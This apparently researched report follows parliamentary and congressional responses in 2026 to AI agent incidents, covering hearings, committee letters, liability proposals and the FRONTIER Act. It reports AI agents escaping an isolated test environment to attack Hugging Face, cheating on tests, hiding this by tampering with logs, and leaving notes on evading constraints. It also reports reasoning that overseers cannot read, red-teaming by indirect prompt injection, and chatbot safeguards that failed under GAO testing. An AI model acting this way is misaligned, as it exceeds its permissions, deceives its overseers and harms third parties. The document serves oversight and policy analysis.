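The committee said in its report that finding vulnerabilities helps defenders only if they can identify which systems are affected and repair them in time. A hospital trust with a small IT department may take months to fix a vulnerability that an attacker can exploit within days.

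### Withdrawing a dangerous model

According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Duff Gordon and Booth-Smith also said what their companies would do if MI5, MI6, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ or AISI warned them that a model was dangerous. OpenAI would investigate at once and treat the warning as a top priority. If it controlled the model, it could pause training or deployment, or decide against a release. Anthropic would withdraw a model from the market if one of the agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous.

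One condition of these promises is that the evidence must convince the company, so the business that would lose the sales makes the final judgement. In the published accounts, neither company named a standard of proof or a deadline.

The other condition is control. Both men acknowledged that their companies' models can run on other firms' infrastructure, and Duff Gordon admitted that OpenAI doesn't always control a model when someone else provides it. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but on a partner's servers it needs the partner's cooperation or a contract that lets it require the shutdown.

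Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are even harder to withdraw, because neither the developer nor the government can shut down copies once they have spread.

A statute could let a regulator, rather than the companies, judge the evidence and decide when to act. It would do less to control the models themselves, because Parliament could oblige cloud companies operating in Britain to suspend a model when ordered, but could not recall copies of the weights from computers abroad.

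### What the officials conceded

De Zoete gave evidence in the last hour, alongside Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones, a senior civil servant in the business department. De Zoete accepted that AISI could not stop a company from releasing a model, even one AISI thought dangerous. He said AISI does not certify models or give verdicts for or against them. An MP asked Little whether the whole regime was voluntary, and she replied that for the moment it was.

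This was already public. The Commons Library had described AISI's position in its briefing the day before, and Narayan had used the word "voluntary" in Parliament a year earlier. The MPs now had it on the record from the officials responsible, along with what Byrne described as an admission that the government had not decided how or when it would act. Byrne told Wired that Little's answer was more telling because the head of MI5 had warned about AI and biological weapons the same afternoon.

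Because the officials spoke last, their answers also undermined what the companies had just promised. Anthropic had promised to act on convincing evidence from bodies such as AISI. AISI could give a company alarming test results, and a responsible company would probably act on them. But AISI does not issue verdicts, so there is no formal finding that would oblige a company to keep its promise, or from which the public could learn that it had broken it.

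One argument for AISI's reticence is that developers hand over unreleased models partly because AISI can't use what it finds to block their release. If a test might lead to a ban, company lawyers would have reason to limit what AISI saw. AISI would then need a legal right to the access it now gets by asking.

### The reasons against a statute

Ministers had defended the voluntary regime before the session. In August Narayan told Reuters that the government's priority was to protect the public, and that it cared more about effective safety than about how it was achieved. He said he would consider regulation if the existing arrangements no longer gave enough protection. The government also argued that regulating AI by its uses leaves room for innovation while existing regulators handle the risks in their own sectors.

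Narayan did not say what would count as failure, although OpenAI and Anthropic had by then disclosed break-ins by their models. In September Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, urged people to be neither "complacent" nor "hyperbolic" and to have confidence in British safeguards.

The Cabinet Office argued that the risks cross borders and that no country can deal with them alone. The MPs accepted much of this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) acknowledges that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. It also describes the growing number of Chinese open-weight models as easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. A British licensing rule would do little about a model that a Chinese company had already published online, but it could still bind OpenAI or Google,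 which want British customers and have staff and assets in the country.

Some regulators raised a more practical objection, telling the Joint Committee on Human Rights that their greatest difficulty was a shortage of resources rather than of legal powers. More money might well help a regulator deal with a biased recruitment tool. But no regulator has the legal power to act on frontier models before release, so more money would not help there.

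### "Guardrails for growth"

The committee approved its report, the eleventh of the parliamentary session (HC 689), by 10 November and published it on 18 November. The MPs presented safety as a condition for economic growth, arguing that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. They cited OECD estimates that AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and calculated from these that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

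According to a UK Parliament transcript, Narayan had made a similar point to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February, saying that Britain would benefit only if people adopted AI with trust. He and the committee disagreed about whether voluntary testing was enough to earn that trust. The OECD's figures cannot show who was right, because they estimate how much AI could raise productivity and don't cover the effect of safety legislation on trust.

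The core of the report is a list of ten gaps. The table pairs each gap with the committee's proposal, where the report's summary or SCL's account of the recommendations includes one.

| Gap | Position in autumn 2026 | What the committee proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm | Each company sets its own risk thresholds | Ministers set the limits, with technical advice from AISI |
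| Access to models | Developers choose whether to give it | Independent evaluators get meaningful access to high-risk systems |
| Verification of safety claims | Developers judge their own systems | A regulator can require independent verification |
| Training, testing and internal use | No enforceable rules on containment | A regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| Evidence before release | No general duty to produce any | Mandatory safety assessments with independent scrutiny |
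| Incident reporting | Fragmented arrangements | Mandatory reports of incidents and near misses |
| Power to stop a model | AISI cannot block a release | A regulator can delay or ban deployment and suspend services |
| Irreversible release | Nobody can reliably recall widely copied models | Stronger safeguards, and international cooperation on high-risk releases |
| Liability and redress | Unclear division of responsibility between developers and others | Clear responsibility along the supply chain and routes to compensation |
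| Whistleblowers | Contracts and money can discourage disclosure | Protected channels for raising concerns |

The summer's incidents most clearly shaped the proposal on training, testing and internal use. The committee's safeguards would apply while a system is still in development, whereas Altman proposed tests before deployment in 2023. A regulator with the proposed powers could have told a developer to stop a hacking exercise if the exercise fell within British jurisdiction and the regulator knew about it. Since OpenAI itself was slow to notice the July attack, this power would depend heavily on monitoring and prompt reporting.

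The committee set out five approaches to use together, because it did not think any single kind of law would close all ten gaps. Targeted rules would address well-understood risks, and a general duty on developers to prevent harm would cover unforeseen ones. A framework of digital rights would give individuals protection and remedies, while criminal law would punish people who misuse models. International cooperation, ideally a convention, would extend the rules to developers in other countries.

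The general duty is probably the most ambitious of these. British employers already have a broad duty to protect their workers, and courts and inspectors have had decades to work out what it requires. Frontier model developers have no settled practice to be measured against. The committee would therefore leave much to the new regulator's judgement, at least in the early years.

The MPs wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, which will probably start in 2027. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. Developers would have to get a system reassessed if its abilities, safeguards or uses changed materially.

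Keeping the regulator separate from AISI would protect the cooperation AISI depends on, because developers could keep sharing models with researchers who cannot punish them. But both bodies would need the same scarce experts. The committee recognized that the government cannot manage AI safety without the right skills, and AI companies pay far more for those skills than the civil service does. A regulator without them would have to rely on advice from AISI or the developers without being able to check it.

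### From answers to recommendations

Several of the committee's recommendations closely match what witnesses told it. For example, Duff Gordon named incident reporting as the first thing OpenAI would accept as mandatory, and five weeks later the committee asked for compulsory reports. It went further than he had by including near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. OpenAI's early warning signs in May, weeks before the attack, might have qualified.

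De Zoete's evidence led the committee to propose a power to stop a deployment. His answers made it hard to rely on AISI for this, so the committee proposed giving the power to a new regulator and keeping AISI as an adviser.

The recommendation on irreversible release is less closely connected to the session. Duff Gordon's remark about models that others provide concerned companies with which OpenAI presumably has contracts, whereas the committee worried more about widely copied models, where there is no contract to enforce. His answer still supports the committee's reasoning, because a developer that can lose control of a model on a partner's servers will certainly have no control over a copy that strangers have downloaded.

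The MPs knew of some of these problems before the hearing, and had asked about compulsory testing and incident reporting in their letters three weeks before anyone gave evidence. On 13 October, witnesses confirmed the problems even though they had something to lose by doing so. OpenAI told the committee that it agrees with mandatory reporting, which gives a recommendation for it more weight.

The former employees may have influenced the report's overall judgement more than they influenced any one proposal. The report cites five answers, numbered between 6 and 23, for its claim that frontier AI "is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". If the committee followed the usual Commons practice of numbering questions from the start of an inquiry, those answers came early in the 13 October hearing, while the former employees were speaking.

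### The Prime Minister's evidence and the government's reply

On 30 November, twelve days after the report appeared, Prime Minister Andy Burnham went before the Liaison Committee for the first time. The committee consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees and questions the prime minister on any subject.

LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham read aloud from a letter AISI had sent him that weekend. AISI warned him that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It said it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham was less guarded, and told the MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to cause significant harm.

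Burnham cited a recent cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take some services offline. He said the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not yet identified them, and there was no evidence that they had taken personal data. Burnham also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, so part of the rise could reflect victims becoming more ready to suspect AI.

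Burnham proposed four safeguards. People should stay in control of AI systems and be able to tell when something has gone wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.

News reports differ on the fourth. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, describes it as keeping the technology away from "bad actors", while IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes it as making sure that AI benefits the public, for example in medicine. LBC's version includes both, so the other two probably each reported half of what he said.

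Burnham's safeguards on incident reporting and independent checks cover two of the ten gaps the committee identified, and his call for human control overlaps with its concern about containment. He did not include a power to halt deployment, a liability regime or protection for whistleblowers. He presented his four safeguards as aims for international agreement. Britain would hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he hoped the group's leaders would sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at their summit that November.

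This came closest to what the committee had asked for on international policy. The committee wanted ministers to publish objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, with negotiating priorities, named ministers and milestones. Burnham had supplied priorities and a date for the summit. AISI was also due to publish proposed international technical standards before the G20 met in Miami. But the committee had warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home, and press accounts of Burnham's evidence mention no commitment to a domestic bill.

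An international agreement would also need the United States, where most of the leading Western developers are based. President Trump had said in September that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. The Associated Press noted that the US government's AI testing body receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

At home, Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. A Cabinet committee brings ministers together to settle policy across departments. It can agree to draft or oppose a bill, but it cannot give AISI or anyone else a legal right to test a model. Burnham also admitted that colleagues had to persuade him to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, and said he was now extremely relieved that he had.

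He continued to deal with the companies directly. On the Saturday before the session he had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, about the pace of development, and he planned to call Altman. On the day of the session Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. The company chose the length of the delay itself, as it had with its pauses in the summer.

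Burnham's evidence was not the government's formal response to the committee's report, and whether the report influenced his plans is a separate question. Governments are expected to respond to a select committee's report within two months, in this case by 18 January 2027. The committee intends to keep its inquiry open, track what happens to its recommendations and return to questions that ministers leave unanswered.

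## The US Congress and unauthorized AI agents, 2025 and 2026

US congressional committees have stronger legal powers, including the subpoena, than the Commons committee that questioned four AI companies in October 2026. But in 2025 and 2026, most of the lawmakers who wanted to use these powers on AI companies were Democrats, and Republicans controlled both chambers.

### Who can call a hearing

The majority party in each chamber chairs its committees. The chair decides when to hold a hearing and on what subject, and has the main say over who testifies. The senior member from the other party, called the ranking member, can usually invite a witness too, but only once the chair has called a hearing.

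Stanciuc (2026) reports in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* that House Democrats could not convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena after the July attack on Hugging Face. Those decisions belonged to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Republican committee chairs.

Members of the minority can still write letters to companies. A letter needs no vote and no chair's consent, but the company has no duty to answer. It may answer anyway, since silence looks bad and the minority may win the next election.

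### The letters of August 2026

On 10 August Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters. In the first, he and 18 colleagues asked Johnson to immediately schedule open hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. According to *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the ranking member of the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity, co-led the letter. Johnson had met Sam Altman in June, called the meeting productive and spoken of a light-touch framework for AI. Seven weeks after the letter, he met the executives at the closed White House meeting that produced the September accord.

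The other two letters went to Altman and to Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In all, 29 of the 435 House members signed them. All 29 signed the letter to OpenAI, and 22 also signed the one to Anthropic. Each letter asked the company to publish its logs of the incidents and to answer a list of questions by 24 August.

In the letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), members of Congress asked OpenAI 23 questions, many with several parts. They asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether anyone had warned the company of the danger, and what risk level it had assigned to the models under its own safety framework before the test began. They also asked about a Reuters report that an agent had left notes on how other agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints, and requested details of every such case. The last question asked what OpenAI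 still did not know.

Anthropic got 17 questions. The most technical concerned the company's early view that the break-ins were operational failures, because the models had believed the internet connection was simulated. Anthropic appeared to have based this view on the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. In the letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), the members pointed out that Anthropic's own researchers had found such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested its explanation in any other way, such as by examining the model's internal activity or repeating the runs under changed conditions. Anthropic later revised its view of the incidents, though there is no evidence that the letter prompted the change.

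These questions were much better informed than most of the questions senators asked Altman in 2023. The members had more information because the companies, Hugging Face and Britain's AISI had already published accounts of what happened.

### The companies' replies

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. Casar (2026) wrote back two days later that the response was insufficient. OpenAI had referred him to its conference presentation, its blog post, the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, but had not released the logs.

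Casar listed nine questions he considered unanswered. OpenAI had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without authorization, although a footnote in its reply acknowledged earlier activity in May and June. It had not named any law enforcement or government agency with which it had shared information about the attack. It also had not explained what happened to the credentials and data that the agents took.

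Anthropic also replied, but in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), Casar complained that the company had not fully answered most of the questions. He stressed that it had not said how many times in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside the limits set for it. He gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full, but again had no means of enforcing the deadline.

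Casar was not a neutral judge of these replies, because in September he became the House sponsor of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. But his office published OpenAI's reply, so anyone can check his main complaint against the company, and the reply did mostly refer members of Congress to documents that were already public.

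On 31 July Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, had joined Ramirez in asking OpenAI for a briefing. A chair's signature gives a letter more weight, though Ogles could have called a public hearing instead. The letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), is less than two pages long and has no numbered questions. Ogles and Ramirez wanted to know how developers could better secure their test environments. They also worried that safeguards against misuse can stop defenders from using a model to investigate an attack, a problem Casar's letters didn't mention.

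### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had questioned Altman in 2023, chaired a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. In September he opened an investigation into OpenAI. He gave Altman until 1 October to hand over information about the attack, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, an Associated Press report, covers the investigation and a separate request made the same day by Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, who asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models.

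The day before that deadline, Hawley held his hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told reporters that the invitation had arrived only on the Friday before, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

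Five days is short notice for a chief executive to testify under oath about an incident that has already led to a lawsuit and a Senate investigation. But the dozens of meetings show that OpenAI had time for Congress and was willing to talk to lawmakers without an oath and usually without a public transcript.

Five witnesses testified under oath:

- Chris Painter, president of METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models
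- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president of Dragos, which protects industrial control systems
- Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who gave evidence in London two weeks later

None of the Senate witnesses worked for a frontier developer, so the senators had no company representative to question about the critics' evidence. In London, MPs could put such evidence to the companies within the hour.

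### What METR can see

Painter made new details of the July attack public. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his figure of about 10,000 agents launched during the evaluation. On that figure, about 12% joined the shared message board and 7% took part in the attack. Painter told the senators that the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. He described the break-in at Hugging Face as an offshoot of this larger effort to cheat.

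*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) begins with the need for reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems do. METR can supply some of this information because it works with developers. But when it investigated the July attack, it could see little outside the dates OpenAI had set, 26 June to 13 July. According to Casar, METR left open whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's ranking member, was concerned that many incidents may never become public.

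In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), Painter explains that agents are also often too fast and numerous for people to supervise in detail, so companies use other AI systems to watch them.

Painter asked the government and the companies to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well their safeguards work and when agents misbehave. METR's own investigation had not covered how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

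Investigators rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Hobbhahn described how they could struggle to understand that reasoning even with better access. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in a way people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English that people could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said one could train another model to translate, but he thought that solution was brittle.

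If this kind of reasoning spreads, an investigation like the one into the July attack will be much harder, because those investigators learned from the agents' written reasoning that some agents suspected the attack was unauthorized. Hobbhahn wanted the law to keep agents' reasoning readable. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hobbhahn also proposed "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test models throughout development. This would help with the problem of dates, because researchers already inside a company in May could have seen the first message boards.

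Kokotajlo was more concerned about what developers would do next. He expected them to run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and to use them to build better AI. He wanted companies to disclose to third parties their incident logs and how much computing power they use to keep AI under control. He also suggested that Congress could require them to put fewer resources into AI that improves itself.

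### Hawley's case for product liability

Hawley wanted to treat an AI agent like any other product. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. He did not know whether AI might wipe out humanity, and he was irritated by executives who warned of catastrophe while, in his view, avoiding responsibility for the damage their products caused. He also accused them of seeking an antitrust exemption and a role in writing their own regulations.

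Hawley was about to introduce a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Under the plan, described in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, a developer who recklessly designed an agent would be liable for its actions, and a user would be liable for recklessly deploying one. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards.

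In law, recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. That can be hard to prove against a large company. At OpenAI, for example, some staff had seen warning signs weeks before the attack, but a court would have to decide whether the company as a whole had known.

Ohm favoured strict liability for the worst harms: physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. Under this rule, a victim has to show only that the developer's agent caused the damage, not that the developer was at fault. The July attack would probably fall outside it, since nobody was hurt and the agents took a limited amount of data.

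Ohm also thought existing law could do a lot. Victims can bring negligence and product-liability claims in state courts, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Criminal law fits agents less well because many hacking offences require proof of intent, a standard written for people. He expected years of confusing case law if Congress did not act.

The day before the hearing, the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack. It asked for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

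Liability has a clear advantage over the licence Altman proposed in 2023 because it would apply whether or not a model was on sale. A developer would be liable for damage done during its own tests. Courts could also hear these claims without a new agency.

A liability law can work only if somebody discovers the damage, and Anthropic found its break-ins only by searching its own records. If such a law had exposed the company to claims, its lawyers would have had a reason to advise against the search. Liability therefore works better alongside a duty to report incidents, which takes that choice away from the company. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about reporting rules, so this combination might attract some support in Hawley's party.

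A right to sue AI developers would do less about the attacks Gaudette described. He told the senators that AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, though not necessarily creating new kinds of attack. At a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had directed an attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks, and being able to sue after an attack would not give them either.

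### Voluntary pledges and competition with China

The senators met one day after the White House accord, which President Trump had called "morally binding". Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who had chaired the 2023 hearing, replied that companies could stop being morally bound. Kim thought there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments were not enough. Blumenthal promoted a bill he had written with Hawley that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control and use by foreign adversaries.

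Most Republicans on the subcommittee were closer to Trump's position. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed that America must stay competitive with China, and Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared this worry and said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place".

Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet and social media, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. That is a fair point about agents, but it doesn't settle whether China would slow the development of more powerful models, which was Ernst's concern. Ernst's argument is strongest against a pause and much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which would take a developer little time.

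The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Two weeks later, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, one of the four hosts of the 2023 forums, called on the administration to support federal safety standards and more government capacity to test models independently. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR had documented 44 across the major developers. The two figures are not comparable because the senators' total includes any unexpected action still under examination. Without a common definition, Congress cannot tell whether the problem is growing.

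### Developers at the House hearings

Developers had appeared at hearings more often before the July attack. On 17 December 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee's subcommittees on cybersecurity and oversight heard from Anthropic and Google. Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to run much of an espionage campaign, and the committee wanted the company's account.

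In Rev's transcript, *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, opens by citing decades of cyberattacks by hostile nations. Google's written statement, in a file of testimony from the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), describes how the company protects its own models. An internal team runs automated attacks on Gemini to find weaknesses, concentrating on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. Google then trains Gemini on the attacks that work.

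On 4 June 2026 the cybersecurity subcommittee heard from Google again. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the House Homeland Security Committee, also lists Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by leading developers. The other witnesses came from a software security company and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. The witnesses testified under oath, according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. In the opening statement, the chair expressed concern about AI coding tools built on foreign models that Americans could not fully vet.

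The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists the witnesses for the same subcommittee's hearing on 10 December 2026: the head of Dragos, policy specialists from the security firm Armadin and from an industrial cybersecurity coalition, and a fellow of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The list includes no frontier developer.

| Hearing | Frontier developers or their association | Main subject |
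|---|---|---|
| House, 17 December 2025 | Anthropic, Google | Attacks by hostile states and the security of AI models |
| House, 4 June 2026 | Google, Frontier Model Forum | AI coding tools, agents and critical infrastructure |
| Senate, 30 September 2026 | None; Altman declined | Attacks by AI agents and who should pay for them |
| House, 10 December 2026 | None listed | Readiness for a major incident, and risks to encryption |

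In the first two hearings, developers could appear as experts on threats from other people. After July, their own conduct was at issue and they had more to lose by testifying. Neither of the two panels after July included anyone who could answer for a developer under oath. Four hearings are too few to prove that the greater risk kept developers away. Committees choose their own witnesses, and infrastructure specialists are well qualified to speak on the subject of the December 2026 hearing.

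### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill on frontier AI predates the July attack. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft on 4 June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that the draft would have frozen state AI laws for three years and required the most powerful developers to open their models to scrutiny. The sponsors then split the draft so each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject.

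On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, Obernolte introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes rules under which companies that train frontier models would have to disclose information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and have their work reviewed by independent verification organizations. Firms that only use other companies' AI tools would have the lightest obligations.

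The bill would also set one national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The standard would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, drew the most opposition to the original draft.

These duties would have helped Congress in August, because a reporting rule could have obliged OpenAI to supply some of what Casar asked for, whichever party held the chair. The law's definition of an incident would matter, since the early signs in May harmed nobody outside the company and might not have counted. The duties Saxena describes do not include a licence like the one Altman proposed in 2023, or the kind of power to stop a test that the Commons committee later recommended.

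After the attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had signed the letter to OpenAI, tried to add language to the FRONTIER Act on containment, the measures that keep an AI system inside its test environment. In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported in August that Subramanyam also wanted a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Containment rules would address the July failure more directly than a duty to publish a risk plan, because OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

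Congress moved more slowly than Obernolte had hoped. "It is a frustratingly slow process," he told a broadband industry conference. In mid-September he was still waiting for a first hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee, which he hoped to get in November. He thought the separate bills might then be combined into a single package and reach the House floor in December. Other parts of the package had cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor.

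Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thought Congress could move quickly on disclosure, transparency and outside audits, because large developers and safety advocates both supported them. But if Congress did not pass the bill before its term ended in January 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### An audit and the next Congress

Minority members can also obtain evidence by asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, to investigate. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked it to test whether widely used chatbots would help someone plan an attack. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* reports that GAO staff covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four applied their safety restrictions at first, but each eventually produced potentially harmful information.

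Anyone can use the chatbots, so GAO could test them without a developer's permission, unlike METR, which had needed OpenAI's. That made GAO's evidence unusually independent. But the same method doesn't work for a model that a company uses only internally, like the main one in the July attack. Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI replied that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT months earlier and that its safeguards had improved considerably since then, a claim that would take another test to check.

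Hassan announced that one of the Senate Homeland Security Committee's first hearings in the new Congress would cover AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. She could promise a hearing because Democrats were about to take control of Congress, whereas Casar had only been able to ask Johnson for one.

After the change of control, lawmakers will still have to decide what a law should contain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that the leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports. Lawmakers had not agreed on which of these to include in a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state rules. Trump can also veto any bill, and he has resisted measures that might hinder the industry.

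## The New York City Council hearing of October 2026

Four AI developers testified under oath before the New York City Council five days after Hawley's Senate hearing, which no developer attended. The council makes law for only one city and has far less authority than Congress on national security, but its leader wanted the companies to appear and was willing to subpoena them if they refused.

### How the council got its witnesses

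*New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Julie Menin, the council's Democratic speaker, had called Sam Altman and other company heads to testify on 5 October. No chief executive came. Menin announced on 28 September that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would send staff instead. According to Menin, Meta agreed without pressure, but the other three confirmed only after the council explicitly threatened to subpoena them (The Riverdale Press, *Major AI firms will testify in front of city council, Menin says*, 2026).

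The council had rarely carried out such threats. City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) explained in August that a target could fight a subpoena in court, and that a win for the target would weaken every later subpoena. "Even the threat of a subpoena can be more useful than the subpoena itself," said Alex Camarda of Reinvent Albany, which campaigns for open government.

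It is hard to say how much the threat mattered. The same four companies went before the Commons committee in London eight days later on an ordinary invitation, so they may have decided that staying away would look worse than attending. But when Hawley invited Altman without such a threat, OpenAI sent nobody to his hearing.

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, did not reply to the council, so Menin and the council's general counsel issued a subpoena on 28 September ordering Musk or another representative to testify. It was Menin's first subpoena as speaker, according to Tissera (2026) in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*. The company replied by letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

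Menin called this a "direct violation of the subpoena" and said the council would go to court. Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which draws on CNBC's coverage, reports that the company then agreed to appear on 16 October. No judge had to decide whether the subpoena was valid, so the council can still threaten court action in future disputes.

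BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that SpaceXAI sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government affairs, to testify. Devin Kim, a former employee who alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok, told the council that only three of its 200 technical staff had worked on safety training while he was there. Castillo Madrid testified under oath that she had not known about his dismissal or his allegations. Menin showed that Grok would produce a sexualized image of her within seconds, and Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team could look into it.

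The subpoena had let SpaceXAI choose its own witness, and a witness who knows little faces little risk under oath. It would have been harder to answer "I was unaware" truthfully if the subpoena had called for the company's staffing records or the manager who dismissed Kim.

### A number for the worst case

The council held the 5 October hearing as a Committee of the Whole, so all 51 members could take part. The schedule listed 14 panels and dozens of speakers, including the head of the city's cyber command. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The other three companies sent policy staff: Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta.

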